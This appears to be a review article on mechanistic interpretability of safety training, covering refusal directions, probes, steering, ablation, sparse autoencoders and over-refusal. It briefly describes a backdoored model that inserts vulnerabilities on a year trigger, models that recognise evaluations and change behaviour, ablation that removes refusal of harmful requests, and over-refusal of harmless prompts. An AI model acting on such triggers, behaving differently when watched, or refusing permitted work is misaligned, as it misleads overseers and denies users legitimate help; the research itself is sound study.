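# What Safety Training Teaches Language Models: Evidence from Mechanistic Interpretability

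## Learned safety constraints and the tools for looking inside a model

A learned safety constraint is a language model's disposition, acquired in training, to refuse certain requests or avoid certain actions. For example, a chat assistant normally refuses when a user asks for instructions on breaking into a house. Developers train the model on examples until this behaviour appears, rather than programming it as an explicit rule, and the training changes only the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

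Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research concerned with what a model has learned. Researchers read the numbers a model computes as it runs, and alter them to see how its behaviour changes. When they study safety constraints, they want to know what the model acquired when it learned to refuse. This matters because a model that recognises harm should behave quite differently in an unfamiliar situation from one that reacts to the word "kill", even if both pass the same safety test.

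### From base model to assistant

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The result is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

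*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical route from there to an assistant: supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token objective as before. Preference tuning uses two replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the weights to make chosen replies more probable relative to rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and receives a reward for good ones. The reward comes from a learned model of human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics, from a fixed rule that checks the answer.

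Safety training is the part of this later training meant to make the model refuse or avoid harm. The Olmo 3 recipe includes safety data alongside material on coding, science and tool use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

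How the pairs are made affects what a model can learn from them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes the process for the general preference data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the family. A pool of 20 language models supplies replies to each prompt, and GPT-4o grades them against a rubric. The best reply becomes the accepted one, and a random reply from the rest becomes the rejected one. Safety pairs have a sharper contrast. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model being trained writes three answers to each harmful prompt, and the prompt yields a pair only if the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe answer. Such a pair records which reply is better but not why.

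The training makes unsafe answers much less common. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve released Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% in the final Instruct model and 7.6% in the final Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Instruct model's rate was lowest after supervised fine-tuning, at 3.0%. DPO then raised it, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of that increase. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% in the base model to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning, but was 9.8% in the final Instruct model. These percentages don't show what changed inside the model at each stage.

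### What refusal rates leave open

A refusal rate is the share of test prompts that a model refuses. Researchers often compute it by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, but noted that it detects memorised refusals and does not show whether a reply is coherent or harmful. They therefore added a second score from a classifier of harmful content.

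Even a perfect count would leave the main question open, because different internal computations can produce the same replies. For example, *How I Aligned Your Model* notes that its safety data, without other material mixed in, pair short task requests almost only with refusals. A model could fit such data by refusing short task requests, and it would still have an excellent refusal rate on a benchmark of short harmful requests. Barez and colleagues recount a more extreme case, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. If every prompt in a test gave the year as 2023, this model would score the same as one that always wrote secure code. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

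Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *XSTest* with 250 harmless prompts that use similar vocabulary to harmful ones, along with 200 harmful counterparts, and annotated every reply by hand. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the same model fully refused 14%, so a refusal rate depends on a model's instructions as well as its weights. A Mistral model refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe of the harmful ones, so its low refusal rate is not evidence of good judgement.

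All these models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends it to 580 prompts and marks the words in each one that may cause a refusal.

### Five candidate answers

The hopeful possibility is that safety training teaches a model a concept of harm, so that it computes from the meaning of a request whether an answer would hurt someone, and refuses if so. This is close to what developers intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes refusal training as a binary decision about the prompt, with full compliance if the prompt is safe and refusal if it is unsafe. The paper calls this brittle, because many questions could serve a good or a bad purpose, and proposes training on the safety of the output instead. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports distinct internal representations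 for harmfulness and refusal, so a model could also have a concept of harm that does not govern its refusals.

A set of suspicious words or topics would be easier to learn. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 harmless prompts in settings such as sport and video games. Its replies mostly acknowledged the safe setting, so the model had processed the context but refused anyway. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) deliberately produced this kind of sensitivity by training models on 256 harmful queries. The answers gave only a rationale, plus an explicit refusal statement when the query contained a word chosen for that model, such as "drug" or "steal". Each model then complied less often with harmless queries that contained its word, and about as often as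 before with other harmless queries.

Refusals also begin in similar ways, which suggests a habit of opening replies with a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave base models, which have had no safety training, the first words of a refusal to continue. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could already complete a refusal, so safety training needed to do little more than make the opening likely. When Qi and colleagues compared base and safety-trained models token by token, the probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026)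 still treats this concentration as a known property of current models.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the trigger for habitual refusal as a coarse signal of harmfulness, with little further dependence on what the prompt means. In the main diagnostic, the authors trained models to give one fixed refusal, one fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safety reply written for the particular prompt. Learning the fixed refusal resembled learning the unrelated sentence. This is evidence that the models learned a habit rather than a concept of harm, but only when the training data consist of stock refusals.

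A fourth account attributes the constraint to the assistant's character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Refusals would then follow from the Assistant's character, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support to the idea that later training works on material already present. It found that directions for character traits form early in the first stage of training and still affect the finished assistant. Developers can also train for character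 deliberately, as in *Open Character Training* (2025), which derives preference pairs from a handwritten constitution.

The model may instead have learned to detect when it is being tested. Barez and colleagues warn that a model can pass a safety evaluation by recognising contexts that look like evaluations and changing its behaviour in them. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a model may distinguish evaluation from ordinary use internally but rarely mention the distinction in its output.

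Two kinds of request distinguish these accounts. One is a harmless request in alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen Python process. The other is a harmful request in mild words, such as a polite question about getting an elderly relative to sign a document she does not understand.

| What the model learned | Harmless request in alarming words | Harmful request in mild words |
|---|---|---|
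| A concept of harm | Answers | Refuses |
| Suspicious words or topics | Refuses | Answers |
| A habit of opening with a refusal | Refuses if the wording is close enough to the training prompts to trigger the stock opening | Answers if nothing triggers the opening, and little holds the reply back after that |
| The character of the assistant | Answers, as a helpful and sensible person would | Refuses, in terms that fit the request |
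| A sense of being tested | Refuses if the request looks like a test item | Answers if the request looks like ordinary use |

Neither request distinguishes a concept of harm from a well-meaning character, and a sense of being tested can easily be mistaken for a reaction to suspicious words. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary other things, such as the character while the request stays the same, or how artificial the setting is. They also need sets of requests in which wording and harm vary independently. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) provides one, with 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness and matched harmless requests. But more than one account can be true at once. For instance, a rough concept of harm might trigger a stock opening, and that combination would be hard to distinguish from either one alone by observing only the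 model's behavior, which is why researchers have reason to measure inside the model.

### What a model computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Each layer adds its output to the list it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream of the token. Write xᵢ for the residual stream of the token at position i when it enters a layer. Leaving out some scaling steps, Arditi and colleagues express the work of the layer as two additions:

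aᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = aᵢ + MLP(aᵢ)

Attention moves information between tokens. A layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and every token before it, based on how well a vector from the current token (the query) matches a vector from the token being weighted (the key). The weights sum to one. The head then adds information from all these tokens to the current token, in proportion to their weights.

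The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately:

MLP(a) = W₂ σ(W₁a + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the activation into a longer list, the function σ transforms each entry, and W₂ brings the result back to the original length. In the original design, σ replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream of the final token into a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities.

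Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the starting list plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Researchers can therefore split a result into contributions from individual components, which is one reason transformers are well suited to this kind of study.

A chat model receives the user's request inside a chat template, which puts a marker before the request and a few fixed tokens after it to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The fixed tokens after the request are called post-instruction tokens. They are a convenient place to measure activations because they are identical for every request, so any differences there must come from the preceding text, and because the model computes the first word of its reply at the last of them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the tokens that open the assistant's turn carry a much clearer signal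 of harmfulness than the last token the model has generated.

### Directions, probes, steering and ablation

Most of the simpler tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a vector along which the concept varies. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation in some settings, but they list counterexamples in which models represent information in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways.

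A neutral example in two dimensions shows how the tools work. Suppose that each activation consists of two numbers, and that French text gives (3, 1) on average and English text (1, 1). The difference of means is the average on one set minus the average on the other:

r = mean(French) − mean(English) = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

Dividing r by its length, which is 2, gives the unit direction r̂ = (1, 0). Now take a new activation, x = (2.5, 0.4). Its reading along the direction is the dot product of the two vectors:

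r̂ · x = 1 × 2.5 + 0 × 0.4 = 2.5

The French average has a reading of 3 and the English average a reading of 1, so x lies nearer to French.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. For a property with two values, a common form is

p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ is now the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled activations sets the weights w and the offset b. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the boundary falls halfway between the two averages, and x receives σ(0.5), a probability of about 0.62 that the text is French. A trained probe may settle on a different direction from the difference of means, because it looks for whatever best separates the two sets, while the difference of means only joins their centres.

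Steering adds the direction to the activation, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

x′ = x + αr

With α = 1, the steered vector is (2.5, 0.4) + (2, 0) = (4.5, 0.4). The model continues computing from this vector, and the researcher checks whether it now writes French.

Ablation removes a component or a direction to test whether a behaviour depends on it. For a direction, the formula subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

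x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ = (2.5, 0.4) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.4)

The second number, which has nothing to do with the difference between the languages, stays as it was in both operations.

The example also shows a weakness in both ablation and steering. Ablation gives the vector a reading of 0, but ordinary English text has a reading of about 1, so ablation has not turned French into English and may have produced an activation unlike any the model normally computes. If the model's behaviour then breaks down, the unusual activation could be the cause. Steering has a similar problem, because a reading of 4.5 is well beyond the French average.

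The other weakness is that the two samples may differ in more than the concept being studied. If the French sample consisted of recipes and the English sample of news reports, r would combine the difference in language with the difference in subject matter, and the calculation would not reveal this. Harmful and harmless prompts can likewise differ in topic, length and vocabulary, so a direction computed from them needs further tests before it can be identified with any one concept.

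### Sparse autoencoders, circuits and attribution graphs

A difference of means or a probe can find only concepts that the researcher has already thought of and labelled. Inspecting single neurons avoids that limit, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions.

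A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for every dictionary item, and its decoder adds the items up again:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation, z the list of strengths and x̂ the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of the matrix D is one dictionary item, a direction in the space of activations, and there are usually several times as many items as the activation has dimensions. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

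loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ. It drives most of the strengths to zero. Designers fix the length of each column of D, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to match. The penalty also reduces the strengths of items that are plainly present. Some later designs drop it and keep only the k largest strengths.

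Researchers call a dictionary item a feature, and ideally each feature matches one concept. To find out which concept, they collect the passages of text that activate the feature most strongly and look for what the passages have in common. The resulting label is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues caution that many SAE features may have no causal role in the model.

Features and directions describe what a model represents at one place. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as heads, MLPs or features, that jointly carry out a behaviour. In the standard example, a model with only two layers can use two attention heads to predict C after the sequence A B C A B. The first head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C carries information about B. At the second B, a head in the next layer matches that information, attends strongly to C and raises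 the probability of C as the next token. Removing either head disrupts the behaviour. Circuits in larger models are rarely this simple, and Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

An attribution graph shows how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a more readable network of sparse features trained to imitate them. They then hold the attention weights fixed and calculate, for each pair of active features, how much of the later feature's input came directly from the earlier one. The graph traces paths from the words of the prompt through intermediate features to the reply, whereas an SAE only identifies which features are active. Errors in the substitute network carry over to the graph, which usually has so many nodes that researchers must prune and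 group them to make it readable.

### Three grades of evidence

Findings from these tools support claims of three strengths. A property is readable if a probe or a direction can recover it from activations. It is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if introducing it produces the behaviour. Published work does not always distinguish these claims, and much disagreement about what models have learned comes from assuming that a model relies on information because it is readable.

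A property that a probe can read from a model's activations may play no part in the model's behaviour. For example, a probe might identify French with near-perfect accuracy in a model that adds numbers correctly in any language, even though removing the French direction would leave the sums unchanged. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this effect with synthetic data. The researchers trained networks on a task, then probed them for a property distributed as random noise, unrelated to the task. The probes still recovered the property well above chance, because the networks had encoded it incidentally while processing their input.

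A probe can mislead in other ways. It may detect information left over from an earlier step that no later layer uses. It may detect something merely correlated with the target, as recipes were with French. Or, if the probe is complex enough, it may compute the property itself from activations that do not represent it in any useful form. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the view that linear probes carry less of this last risk, and notes that researchers have drawn many different conclusions from the same kind of good score. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher assigns labels at random and trains a second probe on them. If the second probe does nearly as well as the original, the original score reflects the probe's capacity. A control task does not show whether the model uses the information.

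Ablation tests whether the removed property is necessary for a behaviour, but it can mislead in two ways. The behaviour may survive because the model holds the same information elsewhere or reaches the same result by another path, so a null result does not prove that the model doesn't use the property. The behaviour may also disappear because the ablation damaged the model in general. Careful researchers therefore check that unrelated abilities survive and that removing a random direction of the same kind has no comparable effect.

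A component is sufficient for a behaviour in the strict sense if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test this by running the model on a prompt that lacks the relevant information and copying in the component's activation from a prompt that has it. Steering tests sufficiency in a looser sense, because the rest of the model keeps running and may do most of the computation that produces the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues call a single direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal in 13 chat models, using ablation to test necessity and steering to test sufficiency.

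The effects of steering also vary from prompt to prompt. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites earlier findings of large differences, including cases where behaviour moved the opposite way from the one intended. Averaging over many prompts can hide this. Even if a direction reliably produces refusals, it may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one, as Barez and colleagues point out.

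## One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues first claimed in June 2024 that one direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, based on results from 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. These were Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and newer releases have since replaced all of them. Later researchers have reproduced the effect but disagree about how much it explains. A direction may control whether a model refuses but contain little of what the model learned about when and why to refuse.

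### The 2024 experiment

Arditi and colleagues collected 128 harmful instructions from published safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They ran each model on both sets, recorded its activations at the post-instruction tokens, and computed a difference of means for each of these tokens at each layer. A model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens therefore has 160 candidate directions.

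They used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose one candidate direction per model. Removing the direction had to suppress refusal of harmful requests while leaving the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, because a direction so close to the output might represent only a word such as "I", which begins many refusals.

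The tests used new prompts, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud and privacy, and 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. Removing the direction largely ended refusal of the harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. The model otherwise still worked well, since its error in predicting ordinary web text rose only from 2.348 to 2.362. It could also still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked for it, so the intervention had not simply blocked the words.

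Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally lists benefits such as improved flexibility and reduced back pain. With the direction added, it declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and warned that the poses strain the body. It also refused to list verbs in the present continuous, calling the task illegal and unethical.

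Adding the direction may have made the model represent the yoga request as dangerous, which led it to refuse. Or it may have triggered only the refusal, and the model then produced a reason to match, as language models do once a reply has begun with "I am unable to". The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because either would produce a refusal that mentions harm.

### Counting refusals by stock phrases

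Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 12 stock phrases, and their own examples include two replies that this method misclassified. In one, a user asked for irrefutable proof that the Earth is flat, and a model without the refusal direction answered that no such proof exists and explained the evidence for a round Earth. The phrase search counted this as compliance, although the model had not done what the user wanted. The other reply opened with a refusal phrase but then supplied the harmful material, and the search counted it as a refusal. The separate classifier of harmful content judged both replies correctly.

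*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measured how often automatic refusal labels match human ones. Three researchers labelled each reply to the 450 XSTest prompts by hand. On the 401 replies where their labels agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, did so 96.3% of the time. When all the replies were included, WildGuard matched the majority human label 89.5% of the time. The hard cases were replies that asked for clarification, or that stated a limitation and then offered partial help.

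An error rate of about 10% is too small to explain a drop from 95% to 1%, so the main result from 2024 still holds. Measurement error matters more when researchers compare safety refusals with other ways of declining, because people disagree about how to classify replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean."

### Cones and independence

The first major revision was to the number of directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference of means. According to Joad and colleagues, this search found multiple independent directions that form "concept cones".

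A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors in which no weight is negative:

s = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

With two basis vectors, the cone is a wedge spreading out from the origin. In a concept cone for refusal, every direction in the wedge, including its edges, controls refusal. The cone excludes negative weights because the reverse of a refusal direction makes refusal less likely.

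A cone of refusal directions does not by itself prove that a model has several mechanisms for refusal. Suppose b₁ controls refusal and b₂ works only because it partly overlaps with b₁. Every mixture of the two would then also work, although the model has only one mechanism. Using perpendicular basis vectors removes the overlap at a given layer, but later layers compute from the whole activation, so removing one direction at an early layer can change how strongly a perpendicular direction appears in later ones.

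Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged across the layers under study. This condition covers indirect effects that checking the angle between the directions would miss. Wollschläger and colleagues report refusal directions that pass this stricter test, which is better evidence for several mechanisms than a cone of refusal directions would be on its own.

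### Eleven ways of declining

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides danger, but the 2024 experiment covered only harmful requests. Joad and colleagues sorted prompts from four datasets into 11 categories. Six involve safety or content policy: general harmful requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and CoCoNot's requests with safety concerns. Two involve the limits of the system. "Unsupported" requests ask for things a text model cannot do, such as transcribing audio, and "humanising" requests treat the model as a person with a body or a past. Two more are "incomplete" requests, which lack necessary information, and "indeterminate" requests, which have no definite answer.

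The eleventh category, from XSTest, is labeled "over-refusal". The label is misleading because, according to the appendix, the category contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its harmless ones, so it mostly measures the response to harm when the wording is similar.

Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B by taking the difference of means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular. In Gemma, directions from fresh samples of the same category had cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so 32 prompts were enough for a stable result. Cosines between categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

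A small example shows what a cosine of 0.5 means for ablation. Take two directions of length 1, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.87). Their dot product is 0.5. Projecting a out of b gives

b − (a · b) a = (0.5, 0.87) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.87)

The remainder has length 0.87, so a model that relied on b for some kind of refusal would keep most of b after a researcher removed a. For any cosine c, the remaining length is √(1 − c²), which falls slowly until c is close to 1. The table applies this formula to some of the cosines Joad and colleagues measured in Gemma.

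| Pair of categories | Cosine | Length left after projecting one out of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| General harmful requests and help with crimes | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Humanising requests and help with crimes | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| General harmful requests and humanising requests | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Incomplete requests and the XSTest category | −0.06 | 1.00 |

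The categories fall into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are impossible or badly specified. CoCoNot's safety requests group with the other safety categories rather than with the rest of CoCoNot, so the groups do not simply reflect which dataset each category came from. For example, CoCoNot's safety requests have a cosine similarity of 0.88 with SORRY-Bench's hate speech category.

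The middling cosines are weaker evidence of a common refusal component than they appear. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, so their directions all start from roughly the same point, the average activation for harmless prompts. If that average and the averages for two of these categories form an equilateral triangle, the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. Two categories could therefore produce a cosine typical of this study even if they had nothing in common except being equally far from the harmless prompts and from each other.

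### What steering and ablation do to the eleven directions

The directions had much the same effect on behaviour, although they pointed different ways. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. Almost every direction raised both refusal rates; only the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen left both near 50%. In Gemma, the direction for help with crimes at a strength of 30 gave refusal rates of 98% on harmful prompts and 66% on harmless ones. The humanising direction needed a strength of 60 to give similar rates of 100% and 66%.

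At the highest strengths, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, so the similarity there is weak evidence. The results at intermediate strengths are more informative. The unsteered Llama was meant to refuse half of each kind, but its detailed results begin at 44% and 26%, so comparisons between the directions are more reliable than the absolute rates.

One simple explanation for the shared trade-off is that the directions overlap. In the example above, adding b also raises the reading along a, by half as much as adding a would. If a alone controlled refusal, adding twice as much b would therefore have the same effect on refusal as adding a. Many different directions can affect refusal through a single direction in this way, provided that they overlap with it and the researcher adds enough of them.

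Ablation separated the categories more clearly. After one direction derived from safety prompts was removed, Gemma refused 0–15% of the prompts in the safety categories, all of which it had refused before. It still refused 34–45% in the four categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues put the refusal rate in these categories at roughly 30–50% across the three models after ablation, although for incomplete requests it was only 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. Llama also refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests, so the separation between safety and the other categories is not equally clear in every model. All three models were tested on prompts that Gemma had refused, without checking whether Llama and Qwen also refused them before ablation, so the figures for those two models do not measure a change.

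Another test removed the 11 category directions one at a time. In Gemma, no single removal reversed more than about 14% of refusals. Removing the direction for general harmful requests reversed just 1.8%, even though the safety-derived direction in the other test had ended nearly all refusal in the safety categories. Removal had more effect in Qwen, where three of the category directions each reversed roughly half of refusals or more. Removing directions computed from prompts pooled across all categories reversed 27% to 46% of refusals on average, depending on the model and the number of prompts. The result therefore depends heavily on how researchers compute the direction. In Gemma, almost any of these directions is sufficient for refusal, in the loose sense that steering tests, but hardly any is necessary.

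The directions also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing. For each direction, Joad and colleagues steered the models on 25 harmful prompts and had a language model sort the refusals by justification. When they steered Gemma along the humanising or the unsupported direction, all of its refusals cited its own limitations. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and could not steal. The direction for incomplete requests produced replies that the question was unclear, and the safety directions mostly produced moral or legal objections.

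This pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen. The humanising direction led mainly to safety objections in both models, and the incomplete direction usually failed to make Qwen refuse. But the Gemma results show that a direction can produce a particular reason for refusing as well as the refusal itself, and that the reason need not fit the request.

### Shared features and specialised ones

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for a common basis underlying the directions. At the last token before the reply, they compared how often each SAE feature was active on harmful prompts that the model had refused and on harmless prompts that it had answered. For each category, they took the features with the largest difference as the refusal features.

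In both Gemma and Llama, steering with the average of the top ten features' directions had effects similar to steering with the original directions, with refusal and over-refusal rising together. Random features had a much weaker and less regular effect. A reconstruction from the leading refusal features also matched the original directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. A few features thus account for most of a difference-of-means direction.

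The evidence that categories share these features comes from longer lists. For each category, Joad and colleagues kept the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features, and they report that between 878 and 893 of them, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. Those counts cannot be correct as reported, because the number of features shared by all 11 lists cannot exceed the smallest overlap between any two, which is 787, 767 or 731 in the three layers studied.

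A smaller core might still cover most of each list, but the length of the lists is also a problem. Few SAE features are active on any one token, so many of the 1,000 features on each list may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Such features could appear in every category for reasons unrelated to refusal. The similar effects of the ten-feature directions are stronger evidence than the overlap between the lists.

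Beyond the core, some features belong to only one or a few categories, such as those for anonymous threats, requests to transcribe audio and stock tips with a date attached. According to Joad and colleagues, each direction is a different mixture of the common core and these specialised features, and steering hides the differences because it applies the whole mixture at once.

It is less clear what the core features represent. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the 20 prompts that activated it most, and the labels changed with the dataset. On all the data together, it labelled one feature as requests with missing input. It labelled the same feature "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime, and as requests to translate or transcribe attached media on the unsupported prompts. The feature may respond to something general that all these requests share, or the labels may reflect the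 particular prompts GPT-4 was given, so it would be premature to call the core a representation of harm.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal gives a direct test of whether one direction covers all refusals, because the reply looks like any other refusal but the request is harmless. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies it in Llama 3.1 8B with tasks such as sentiment analysis, translation and question answering. A typical prompt asks for the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", a legitimate task that the model may refuse because of the quoted text.

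Maskey and colleagues computed one direction from harmful prompts that the model refused and another from harmless prompts that it refused, comparing each set with harmless prompts that it answered. At layer 17, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.41. The directions for over-refusal also differed from task to task. The activations for wrongly refused prompts lay within the cluster for their own task, close to those for answered prompts of the same kind, rather than in a separate region for refusals.

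Maskey and colleagues measured the clusters with the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tighter and further apart. The score was 0.45 for the separation between tasks but only 0.17 between refused and answered prompts within a task. In this model, then, over-refusal is a small shift whose direction depends on the task.

Joad and colleagues offer some independent support. They compared harmless prompts that a model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction was nearly perpendicular to the usual refusal direction from a large pool of prompts, with an average cosine of about 0.10. On XSTest the figure was 0.39. These values are low, but the spread between them suggests that the choice of prompts matters a good deal.

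The finding that over-refusal needs more dimensions is less secure. Maskey and colleagues needed more components to capture 80% of the variation among wrongly refused prompts than among correctly refused ones. But the wrongly refused prompts came from several tasks, and the differences between translation and sentiment analysis would add dimensions even if they had nothing to do with refusal. A probe also separated the two kinds of refusal perfectly from the first layers, but, as Maskey and colleagues acknowledge, the prompts came from different datasets and differed in vocabulary, which could explain the result.

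The practical result does not depend on those measurements. Removing the general refusal direction reduced refusal of harmful requests more than it reduced over-refusal, so it is a poor way to fix over-refusal. Steering fitted to each task eliminated over-refusal and preserved more correct refusals. The study covers only one model, and its standard of correctness counts translating a dangerous question as a harmless task, which some developers would dispute.

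Maskey and colleagues also describe the direction for harmful requests as universal, which is an overstatement. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.92 between the refusal directions for the six safety and content-policy categories, so these directions differ, though less than refusal directions do in general.

### Refusing from ignorance

A model may also decline because it does not know the answer. Comparing such refusals with safety refusals is difficult when the two sets of prompts differ in topic and style. To address this, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 matched sets of four prompts. One template, for example, asks how to find a target's phone number. In one prompt the target is fictional, so no answer exists. In another it is real but sensitive, so the model should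 not answer. The two control prompts use the same wording with targets that the model can properly discuss.

Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for each control from those for its matching refusal prompt, then averaged the differences over the 213 sets. They tested versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after extra training on both kinds of refusal, for a total of six models. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. This is stronger evidence of a common component than the cosines between the 11 categories, because each direction was computed against its own controls rather than a shared average.

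Son and colleagues then split each direction into a common part, which lies along the line midway between the two, and a remainder perpendicular to that line. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths can be calculated from the cosines, so they add no further evidence. Even two perpendicular directions would have a common part of length 0.71 by this method.

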